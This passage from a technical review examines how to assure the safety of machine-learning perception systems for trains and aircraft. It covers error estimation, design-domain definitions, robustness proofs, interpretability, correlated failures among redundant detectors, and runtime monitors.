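Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. The classes could stand for red and green signals. They divide the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate is 0.30 per cent if every cell counts equally, but 0.49 per cent if each cell is weighted by how likely inputs are to fall in it, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes in a region where inputs are common.

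The estimate of 0.49 per cent is somewhat suspect, because the same classifier got 1.8 per cent of the ordinary test points wrong. If the data represent conditions in service, as the model assumes, the test error is also an estimate of the failure probability, and it is nearly four times as high. One possible cause is how the method handles cells with no recorded points. It takes the correct answer for each of these cells from a vote among the classifier's own predictions, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong appears almost free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when a classifier performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more inputs.

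The upper bound is also doubtful. The reported figure is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. The paper's formula gives that figure only if the values listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.9 per cent. In either case, the bound does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

Photographs are harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. In a simulated case study, an underwater vehicle must recognise objects such as pipes and gas canisters in images of 196,608 values each. To make the calculation feasible, Dong and colleagues compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the frequencies from these, and test small regions around a random selection of the recorded images. But every region surrounds a recorded image, so the estimated risk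 excludes any kind of object that nobody recorded.

The model is still useful for finding where known errors matter most. It covers only classification, so an obstacle detector would need separate evidence that it locates objects correctly and reports them in time.

### Searching for undiscovered kinds of obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for the kinds of obstacle that a network has not learned to recognise. It builds on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every toy in a series. With ten equally common toys, the average is about 29 packets. If one toy appears in only one packet in 1,000, the average is at least 1,000. For ℓ types with probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, the expected number of draws is:

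E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

The product over all the types is the chance that the collection is complete after about x draws, so the integral adds up the chance that at least one type is still missing.

The test groups obstacle images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network keeps reporting an obstacle. Engineers would calculate these classes from the trained network's mathematics, then draw random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until they had seen every class. They would repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the network is missing obstacles, so the engineers would retrain it and start again.

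Once the runs succeed, the engineers suppose that there is one more class of obstacle, which makes up a share p_u of all obstacles and which the network always misses. They calculate how many more draws would almost certainly reveal it. If it does not appear in those draws, they conclude at the chosen confidence that the known classes are complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to counting misses, which they consider impractical for very small error probabilities. They cite an estimate that an error probability of 10⁻¹² would require about 10¹³ samples. Their test has the same problem, because the chance of drawing no image from the hidden class in n draws is (1 − p_u)ⁿ, the same expression as in the failure-free test. Ruling out a class that makes up one obstacle in 1,000 takes 2,995 draws at 95 per cent confidence, and ruling out one that makes up one in a million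 takes about 3 million. The benefit of their test is that the engineers also check that it has covered every class the network recognises.

The result depends even more on the database. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that it is large and the draws are independent. For the conclusion to apply to a railway, the database must also contain obstacles in roughly the proportions that trains meet. If it contains no picture of a collapsed tent on the track, more draws will not show that the network misses tents.

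Repeated draws from the same database also add less information than the same number of independent encounters would. If the network detects every one of 10,000 independent encounters in a database, the failure-free formula supports a miss rate of about 0.03 per cent. Drawing 3 million times from those encounters would satisfy the formula for a miss rate of one in a million, but it would only repeat the same pictures. If the database consists of video frames, it may contain far fewer independent encounters than images.

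Gleirscher and colleagues do not report applying the test to a trained network. For their risk calculation, they assume an error probability of a few per cent per channel, guided by published results. They then reach the target for the whole system by multiplying the failure probabilities of several channels. They acknowledge that the test takes considerable effort because engineers must repeat it after retraining.

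In a follow-up, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) use the network's internal classes to estimate the remaining error probability with an upper confidence limit. They argue that statistical tests must account for this internal structure to cover the network properly. This could help testers distribute their images better, but they would still have to obtain the images. A railway could collect unusual obstacles from accident reports and drivers' accounts, stage them safely and add them to the database, but it would need a separate estimate of how often each kind occurs in service.

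## What evidence can be given beyond test results?

A test database will always lack some obstacles, such as the collapsed tent, so a safety case also needs evidence that does not depend on the database containing the right image. Engineers can check whether the data cover the stated conditions, whether small changes to an image alter the network's output, whether simulated images are a fair substitute for real ones, and which features the network relies on.

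*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) connects such evidence through a chain of cause, insufficiency, error and failure. For example, training images that show only standing people (the cause) lead the model to recognise people partly by their height (the insufficiency). The model then misses a person lying between the rails (the error), and the train does not brake because nothing later in the system corrects the mistake (the failure). Tests count errors and failures, but evidence about causes and insufficiencies can expose a weakness before any test image has triggered it.

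### Writing down the operational design domain

In a factory, the definition of the operational design domain can be very short. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a camera that inspects welds, for which experts set limits on image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the piece may shift (5 millimetres). The factory can enforce all three limits, but a railway has to operate in weather it cannot control.

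*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* proposes a table that groups conditions into fixed scenery, the environment, moving objects, and influences from the rest of the system. Each row lists a condition, whether it is included or excluded, its range, its expected distribution, and the sensor that measures it. A row for a train's camera might include rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour and show how often each intensity occurs on the line.

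The method treats any condition missing from the table as irrelevant to the system. If nobody lists dirt on the lens, for example, the safety case relies on the assumption that dirt does not matter, and somebody has to check that assumption. The domain is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant condition, and in EASA's guidance experts judge this by reviewing the list.

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) defined the operational design domain (ODD) for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. They started with six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. They then required standard runway markings, a fully visible runway, and only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching. Finally, they limited the domain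 to clear daylight because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes.

That last limit came from the tool, not from an analysis of landings. Narrowing the domain to match the data is honest, provided the aircraft uses the system only in clear daylight. But the limit tends to persist. Cappi and colleagues later added a generator that can simulate weather, yet *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still uses a clear-daylight domain for the same task.

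### Checking the data

A network receives pixels, so the team has to describe the domain as image properties. Mist is expressed as a range of contrast, and the aircraft's position determines where the runway can appear in the image and how large it is. Cappi and colleagues then compared these properties across their training and test images. Both sets contained few images in which the runway fills much of the frame, so the model could perform worse just before touchdown.

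Such a check can find gaps in the data, but its result depends on the reference data. Cappi and colleagues assumed that their test set represented the domain faithfully and compared the training set with it. The two sets could match closely and still differ from what pilots see in service.

The domain itself can also be wrong. The images came from a public collection called LARD, whose first version covered only airports with a single runway. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of commercial traffic uses airports with two or more runways. The new version covers 260 airports, most with several runways. It also allows a roll of up to 30 degrees when the aircraft is far from the runway, so the new domain can include approaches that the old one excluded.

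Bougacha and colleagues also found that a model trained only on runways inside the domain detected 4,632 of 8,178 runways in a band just outside it. A second model, trained with such runways added, detected 7,808. Precision for runways inside the domain fell from 0.70 to 0.63 with the second model. This was largely because the scoring counted the extra runways it found as false alarms, so whether a detection is scored as correct can depend on where engineers set the domain's boundary.

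### Micro-ODDs and the limits of completeness

Thomas and Conrad divide the domain into small parts called micro-ODDs. They suggest writing down the required behaviour for each part, with examples, and then using explanation methods to find which elements of the network produce that behaviour. Engineers could then trace a requirement such as "detect a crouching person at dusk" to part of the model. Thomas and Conrad do not demonstrate this proposal.

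Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tried micro-ODDs on a simulated shunting locomotive in Munich. The locomotive moved from one named track to another around midday in clear weather. They used plain cubes with edges of up to 3 metres to represent obstacles, because any list of obstacles will omit something. They ran 56 tests, combining each of eight situations with six cube sizes and a no-cube case.

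The detector reliably found half-metre cubes but missed those of 2.5 and 3 metres, which are about as large as a freight wagon. A tester who assumed that large obstacles are easy to detect would not have found this fault. The detector grouped laser measurements into objects without using a learned component, and its default settings did not suit large objects. Cubes work well for testing a sensor that measures shape, but a camera model that finds a grey cube may still miss a person.

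The number of micro-ODDs also grows quickly. Six conditions with four levels each give 4,096 combinations, and running the 299-encounter test in every one would take about 1.2 million encounters. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) gives this "state explosion problem" as one reason for preferring a different kind of domain model for railways. A team can merge combinations, but must then justify treating them as alike.

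Dividing the conditions more finely cannot show that the list is complete. Cappi and colleagues note that the list could be infinite, depending on the level of detail. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from recorded data instead of expert lists. This could reveal dependencies that experts overlook, such as low sun occurring with long shadows. But recordings contain only what sensors have already captured. A safety case can reasonably claim that its authors searched for missing conditions in specified ways and dealt with those they found.

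### What a robustness proof covers

Robustness tests such as safe.trAIn's try only a selection of altered images. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to cover every altered image within a limit, which no test could do. A classifier N is robust around an image x, up to a limit ε, if:

N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied an Airbus prototype with about 8,000 artificial neurons that sorts greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The prototype classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the team tried to prove that small changes to those 1,145 images would not change how it classified them.

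| Permitted change | Images with a proof |
|---|---|
| All pixels brighter or darker by the same amount, up to 0.1 | 1,073 of 1,097 |
| The same, up to 0.5 | 958 of 1,097 |
| Contrast higher or lower by up to 10 per cent | 1,103 of 1,145 |
| The same, up to 50 per cent | 839 of 1,145 |
| Each pixel different by its own amount, up to 0.05 | 235 of 1,097 |
| The same, up to 0.1 | 14 of 1,097 |

The rows for brightness and separate pixel changes leave out 48 images whose analysis ran out of time. A brightness change involves one number, while separate pixel changes involve 1,024 and allow far more ways to fool the classifier. At the 0.05 limit, the tool found 325 images for which some change altered the classifier's answer, and it left more than 500 undecided. Airbus does not intend to use this network in a product, but the results helped its engineers develop more robust networks.

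A proof of this kind is strong evidence about haze or a change in exposure, if the permitted change accurately describes them. It is weak evidence about unseen objects. A dark suitcase on a pale taxiway changes some pixels by perhaps 0.5, so a proof that covers changes of up to 0.05 from the picture without the suitcase doesn't cover the picture with it. The proofs also start from images that the classifier got right, and a model can be robust without being accurate. A model that answers "nothing" to every image is perfectly robust, and one that misses a person lying down may miss that person just as consistently at every brightness.

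Verification works better when engineers can state the correct behaviour in terms of the inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a Collins Aerospace benchmark in which a network predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. Engineers can specify that readings within certain ranges must lead to a prediction within a certain range, but nobody can write such a rule to define a person in terms of pixels.

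The other limit is the size of the network. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, a common type of image network, uses versions with two or three layers that classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The verification tools can also be wrong, so the organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that the tool is reliable.

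*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) checks whether an aircraft will reach the runway, which is what a pilot needs to know, rather than whether a network's answer stays the same when pixels change. It adds a mathematical model of how the camera image depends on the aircraft's position, so that existing tools can check the landing system as a whole. The proof holds only as far as real images match that model.

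### Simulated images

Simulation gives engineers exact labels and as many scenes as they want, including scenes too dangerous to stage, but the labels need care. Bougacha and colleagues generated images of the same landing approaches with five tools, three based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators, and found that each tool placed runways slightly differently. An error of a few metres at a runway corner made a label unusable, so they measured the corners separately for each tool. After they removed faulty images, about 110,000 remained.

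They then trained eleven models: five on one source each, five on four sources each, and one on all five. The model trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. It had apparently learned how the simulator looks as well as how runways look. The model trained on all five sources did best on average.

Leaving one source out of training is useful because it tests the model on a kind of image it has never seen, as real use would. The models trained on four sources came fairly close to the one trained on five, which suggests that variety helps. But every image in this comparison was synthetic and showed good weather. Real images may show bad weather or be taken through dirty lenses, so they could differ from all five sources in the same way.

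Cleaning the data may add to the gap. Bougacha and colleagues discarded images with badly degraded or missing runway markings, because these were faults in the imagery. But paint also wears off real runways, so the discarded images may have been among the few that resembled a worn one.

Cappi and colleagues left the comparison with real images to future work, and safe.trAIn could not demonstrate that its synthetic images were an adequate substitute. Without such evidence, simulated tests are still good for finding faults, since a model that misses a simulated person needs attention in any case, but they are weak evidence of how often the model will miss people in service.

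### Looking inside a landing system

A model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. If a railway stages all its training scenes with a crew van parked beside the track, the detector may learn to report a person whenever the van is in view. A detector that has learned this will score well on test images from the same sessions but miss a trespasser when there is no van.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, looked for this kind of problem in a vision transformer that finds the four corners of a runway. The aircraft can calculate its position from the corners, but an error of more than two pixels may shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. Half the test images had an average error below about 1.9 pixels, but much larger errors on some images raised the overall mean to 4.4 pixels.

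The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers assumed that each description z is a sum of a few recurring patterns, which they call atoms:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each d is an atom, and each x gives the strength of that atom in the patch. The K-SVD algorithm chose the 512 atoms, with at most eight active in any patch. These atoms reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation in a sample of the descriptions.

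The researchers next tried to separate content, such as runway edges, from style, such as the colours of one simulator. They measured how often each atom was active in images from each of four LARD sources. An atom active in 5, 5, 4 and 6 per cent of patches probably responds to something that all the sources share, while one active in 17, 1, 1 and 1 per cent probably responds to the look of the first source. They ranked the atoms by how much their activity varied between sources, relative to its average, and called the steadier half "contentful" and the rest "stylistic".

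Finally, they calculated how much the network's last step, which turns the descriptions into corner positions, relies on each atom. Each atom's score combines its average activity with how strongly that step responds to it. Contentful atoms received 82 per cent of the total score. In the examples the researchers displayed, contentful atoms responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and stylistic ones to textures and rendering faults.

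The 82 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because half the atoms are contentful by definition and an atom active in every source may score highly just by being active often. A second model, trained without the first one's pretraining, had a median error of 3.2 pixels but almost the same share, 80 per cent. The share therefore did not distinguish the better model from the worse one, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge.

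They also used the atoms to recognise images missing all four runway corners. A simple formula using about 34 atoms ranked an image with a runway above one without it 96 per cent of the time. A monitor could use this formula during flight, but cropping out the runway is an easier test than fog or an unfamiliar airport.

The same method could detect the van in the railway example. If the van appeared at only one of four sites, its atom would vary strongly between sites and count as stylistic, so a high reliance score would be a warning. But if the crew brought the van to every site, the atom would look contentful. Valentin and colleagues give the similar example of clear skies, which all their sources might share.

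Someone therefore has to judge what each atom represents. Cappi and colleagues suggest doing this by sorting visual cues by how people recognise a runway. Its shape and main markings are essential. Tyre marks help, but the model must also work without them, because not every runway has many. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should have no influence, so a model that relies on it has a bias that engineers should remove.

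### Can a plausible explanation be false?

Valentin and colleagues chose which atoms to show, and displayed only the strongest examples for each. An atom whose examples all show runway markings might therefore respond to any pale stripe, including one on a motorway. A cue could also lie in the part of the description that the atoms do not reproduce. A convincing picture may then lead a reviewer to trust the model more than the evidence justifies, which is worse than having no explanation.

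Engineers can best check an explanation by treating it as a prediction and testing it. If the detector relies on the person in a picture and not on the van, editing out the van should leave the detection unchanged, and editing out the person should end it. Engineers can also switch off an atom inside the network and see whether the answer changes. Valentin and colleagues leave this to future work, so their study shows which atoms the last step gives weight to, but not what would happen without them.

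Even after such tests, explanations are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. One confirmed case of reliance on a van is enough to reject a model, but a harmful cue may remain even when many atoms look sensible. Valentin and colleagues present the separation of content from style as a minimum condition for trusting a model and do not claim that it is enough.

### Combining the evidence

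Burton likewise expects explanations to support other evidence, not to replace it. In his scheme, engineers set a target V for each property they measure, such as coverage of the domain or robustness to noise, and compare it with the result E:

E₁ ≥ V₁ and E₂ ≥ V₂ and … and Eₙ ≥ Vₙ ⇒ the failure rate is acceptable

Burton calls the step shown by the arrow, which is not a proof, a "leap of faith" and says the evidence should make it as small as possible. His analysis of a pedestrian detector for cars shows how to choose that evidence and includes the following entries.

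| Error | Cause | What engineers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The task is not fully specified | Coverage of the operational design domain |
| Missed pedestrian | The network is sensitive to small changes in the image | Robustness to altered images |
| False alarm | The training data contain misleading associations | How well the network separates different concepts |

The van example shows that a misleading association can also cause a missed person, so a railway would need to add that row.

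A good result for one cause does not make up for a bad result for another. If the training data contain almost nobody lying down, a proof that the detector tolerates changes in brightness does not help, however large the changes it covers. The engineers need evidence about people lying down. They could add posture to the domain table, collect or simulate the missing images, check that the network processes simulated people much as it does real ones, and then stage real encounters. If the detector still misses too many people, they can change the training data, restrict where the train runs, or add measures that catch the errors during operation.

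Burton also requires an argument that each measured property affects the rate of dangerous failures. He criticises research that improves a single property without showing this, and asks researchers to demonstrate both the improvement and its effect on dangerous failures. The landing study does not yet meet that standard, because its two models relied on content to nearly the same degree but had clearly different errors.

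## Can redundancy and monitoring make up for an unreliable detector?

If engineers cannot make a detector reliable enough, they can add redundancy or a monitor. Redundancy means using several detectors for the same job, so that one can find a person another misses. A monitor checks a detector while it runs and makes the train slow down or stop when something looks wrong. Each measure helps only if it catches the particular errors the detector makes.

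### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues build their obstacle detector from six channels, each with its own camera and image-processing software. Two channels form a module, one using a neural network and the other preferably using conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and the misses are independent, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16 per cent.

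The train has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that twice a day it meets an obstacle or conditions that degrade the images, such as dense fog. The result is:

missed obstacles per hour = 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

This rate is about 300 times lower than 10⁻⁷ per hour, the stricter of the disputed rail targets. The paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its inputs, 2/24 × 0.0016, multiply to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final figure.

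The quality of each channel matters little in this calculation. Even if every channel missed 10 per cent of obstacles, the final rate would still be below the target, at 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. Almost all of the improvement comes from assuming that the misses are independent.

### How little the modules may share

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as fog, makes several supposedly separate channels fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes the effect on two protective barriers. Let q_cc be the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each fails separately when there is no common cause. Then:

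P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

When q₁ and q₂ are small, their product is tiny, so even a small q_cc can dominate the result.

The same reasoning applies to the three modules on the train. At two demands a day, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all three to miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times in a million. A single module misses 1,600 obstacles in a million, so the system fails to meet the target if all three share more than about 0.075 per cent of those misses.

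| Share of one module's misses common to all three | Missed obstacles per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 300 times lower |
| 0.075 per cent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1 per cent | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times as high |
| 10 per cent | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times as high |

A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would face 730,000 demands a year. If one demand a year involved a grey tarpaulin that no camera could tell from the ballast, the fleet would exceed the target.

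Gleirscher and colleagues guard against both channels of a module failing from the same cause by giving them different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. Bad weather can still affect all the cameras. In fog, consecutive images look identical and show no shapes, while in snow or a sandstorm they look like random noise. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect this and report a fault, which stops the train.

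That is a reasonable expectation for dense fog. But in thin mist, the cameras may show the nearby track clearly but not a person 500 metres away. The images would not be blank, so all six channels could miss the person without any of them reporting a fault.

Radar or laser scanners would help, because they do not depend on daylight. But according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), using different sensor principles can often reduce common factors in perception without removing them entirely. A person lying flat between the rails, for instance, is a small target for any sensor. A fault tree can also hide these common factors, because a standard fault tree for two sensors treats the basic events as independent, as *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) notes. An engineer who enters the misses of a camera and a laser scanner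 as two basic events is therefore assuming they are independent, which the safety case needs to show.

### Programs and networks that fail together

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

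Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and two of those inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and several students tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

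*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents wrote 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and let the majority decide. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected a group to average less than one failure per million inputs, under a hundredth of the real figure.

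Image detectors also share errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran different detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and measured how often all of them were wrong about the same object, counting both false detections and misses. The last column below assumes every detector is wrong as often as the first, independently of the others.

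| Number of detectors | Errors common to all | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.03% |

All three detectors thus shared roughly a third of the first one's errors, whereas the freight train's modules may share only 0.075 per cent of their misses. The choice of detectors made a large difference. Two from the same family, YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n, had 15.6 per cent of errors in common, while two with different designs, FCOS and SSD, had 7.1 per cent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports that similar architectures tend to produce similar errors. Adding cameras helped less than using different networks. When Nagao and Machida ran one network on five cameras mounted side by side, 9.7 per cent of errors were common to all five.

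An image may not contain the information needed for the right answer. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, seven of them neural networks, to recognise land cover types in an aerial image of farmland. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in each of five training runs, mostly because two of the types look alike in the data. Farmland is only an analogy for a railway, but a person in grey clothes on grey ballast could cause the same difficulty.

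Gleirscher and colleagues propose pairing a neural network with conventional image processing, but none of these experiments tested such a pair. It may share fewer errors than two networks do, but the figure of 0.16 per cent for a module is based on the assumption that each channel misses only 4 per cent of what the other misses.

### Can engineers test for independence?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether the two channels in a module are independent. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. The engineers then use a chi-squared test to check whether the pixels marked for one channel are related to those marked for the other. If the test finds a relation, they retrain the network with different data or change its structure.

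This test compares the reasons for the channels' answers, but the safety case needs evidence about their misses. When both channels correctly find a person, both should rely on the pixels that show the person, so two good detectors ought to fail the test. Two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss someone in a dark cutting. Finding no relation is also weak evidence that none exists, especially when the permitted overlap is so small.

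Engineers could instead count how often the modules miss the same obstacle. To show with 95 per cent confidence that all three miss the same obstacle at most 1.2 times in a million encounters, they would need about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss. Testing the complete system as a single unit would take the same number. Redundancy therefore saves no testing unless the engineers have some other good argument that the modules fail independently.

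A modest target is much easier to support. If a railway needs only safe.trAIn's 1 per cent probability of failure on demand, two channels that each miss 4 per cent of obstacles could share more than a fifth of their misses and still meet it. The railway could check this directly, because 299 encounters without a joint miss would be enough to support the target.

### What EN 50129 gives credit for

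EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a way to make a design fail-safe only against random hardware faults, such as a broken camera. It does not accept redundancy as protection against errors in software or in what a network has learned, which can affect several channels at once. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that their detector cannot be certified under the current European railway standards alone. They would use UL 4600, which allows a safety case to account for errors from imperfect learning. A developer who follows UL 4600 still has to justify the claim that the channels fail independently, and the evidence for that is missing.

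The paper's use of EN 50129 is also questionable. It cites one of the standard's rules to argue that the system need not detect triple faults, but in this design a triple fault includes all three modules missing the same obstacle.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor does not have to find the obstacle. It only has to recognise when the detector may be wrong. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. In their survey, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe several methods:

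- A second network learns to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar scenes well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar scene.
- The monitor records which artificial neurons are active on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces an unusual pattern.
- The monitor uses the detector's own confidence, although networks are often confident when they are wrong.

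Monitors that flag unfamiliar images can help with sensor faults or with weather that was missing from the training data. They are less suited to catching a person the detector missed. Someone 500 metres away fills only a few pixels, so the image as a whole may look like any other picture of an empty track. Detectors also make mistakes on familiar images, and many unfamiliar images are harmless. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a monitor by how many of the detector's errors it catches. They report that several monitoring methods did poorly in an independent comparison, despite good results in the original papers.

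Developers need many real misses to measure reliably how often a monitor catches them. If a detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles, it takes about 10,000 encounters with obstacles to collect 100 misses. Artificially blurred images are easier to produce, but a monitor that recognises blur may not recognise the situations in which the detector fails.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Researchers often report how many bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95 per cent of the good ones. On a train that takes ten images a second, such a monitor would reject a good image every two seconds on average. The railway could make the monitor less sensitive or wait for several alarms in a row, but the monitor would then catch fewer errors.

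A monitor can even increase misses. SMIRK's safety cage, an out-of-distribution monitor, discarded many correct pedestrian detections along with the false alarms. A monitor that can only veto detections cannot reduce misses, because it cannot restore an obstacle the detector never reported.

### Checks against other sensors and maps

Plausibility checks compare the detector's output with other knowledge. For example, an object that disappears for only one frame was probably still there. A second camera or a laser scanner can also reveal an object that the detector missed. Ferreira and colleagues cite monitors of each kind and consider a second sensor most useful for tasks that involve shape and position.

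Maps are particularly useful on a railway because the track does not move. A train that knows its position can look up where the next curve begins and compare this with the track detector's output. This check could catch cases where safe.trAIn's system misreads a curve and so places a person in the wrong zone. The map can also list fixed objects such as masts and signals. If the camera cannot find a mast that should be visible 400 metres ahead, it probably cannot find a person there either. But the map does not show where people are, so it cannot be used to confirm that the detector has found everyone.

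Backup systems can depend on a shared component. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a self-driving car with a simple safety layer alongside its learned components. The design guarantees safe behaviour if the learned obstacle detector fails, provided that lane detection is correct. Track detection has the same role on a train. If six obstacle channels all rely on one track detector, an error in that detector can make the train ignore a person whom every channel has detected.

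### Certified control for train signs

Certified control is a stricter kind of output check. The learned component has to supply evidence for its answer, called a "certificate", and a small conventional program accepts or rejects the certificate. Engineers can then focus formal verification on that program.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applied the idea to three German shunting signs. One means stop and the other two allow the train to pass. All three contain the same pair of shapes, at an angle of 0, 45 or 90 degrees. A neural network finds a sign and sends the monitor the image, the sign's position and its type. The monitor looks for two shapes of similar size that do not overlap and checks that their angle matches the sign's type.

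Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs.

| Network | False detections without the monitor | With the monitor | Signs found without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The monitor eliminated almost all false detections but also rejected 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones. This is a good trade for a sign that allows the train to pass, because wrongly rejecting the sign makes the train wait, whereas a false detection could send it into danger. For a stop sign, the dangerous error is a missed detection. The networks already missed about 40 per cent or more of all signs, and the monitor can only increase that share. The train therefore needs a rule that it stays put unless it has positive permission to move.

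Roßbach and Leuschel made the test images by pasting altered copies of a few sign pictures onto photographs taken from trains, so the results may not carry over to real signs. They also have not yet formally verified the monitor. The method is hard to extend to people because it needs a simple description of the object it checks. A person can crouch, carry a ladder or stand half hidden behind a mast, and no pair of shapes covers all of these cases.

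### The cost of stopping a train

Railways have long relied on stopping trains when equipment gives conflicting results. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish system in the Gothenburg area that used two programs to control signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

The freight-train design by Gleirscher and colleagues follows the same principle, but their model simulates only situations with an obstacle or degraded images, so it does not show how often the train would brake needlessly. Each of the six channels adds to the chance of a false alarm. If each channel raised one false alarm per million images, and a single false alarm were enough to stop the train, then at ten images a second the train would stop needlessly about every five hours.

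Monitors have a similar drawback. Imagine 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year and meet one dangerous obstacle in that time. A detector that misses 1 per cent of these obstacles misses ten a year, and a monitor that catches half of the misses prevents five. If the monitor also raises one false alarm per 100 hours on each train, it causes 50,000 needless stops a year, or 10,000 for every miss it prevents. Sudden braking can injure standing passengers, and a train that stops in a tunnel may be difficult to evacuate. A railway could reasonably decide that such a monitor does more harm than good.

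Slowing down is often a better response than stopping. If a monitor detects that the camera can see reliably for only 100 metres, the train can continue at about 47 km/h and still stop within that distance, given the braking rate and one-second delay from the earlier examples. A false alarm then delays the train by a few minutes. Slowing down helps when visibility falls gradually, which a monitor can measure, but not when the detector misses a person in a clear image.

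### When stopping is not an option

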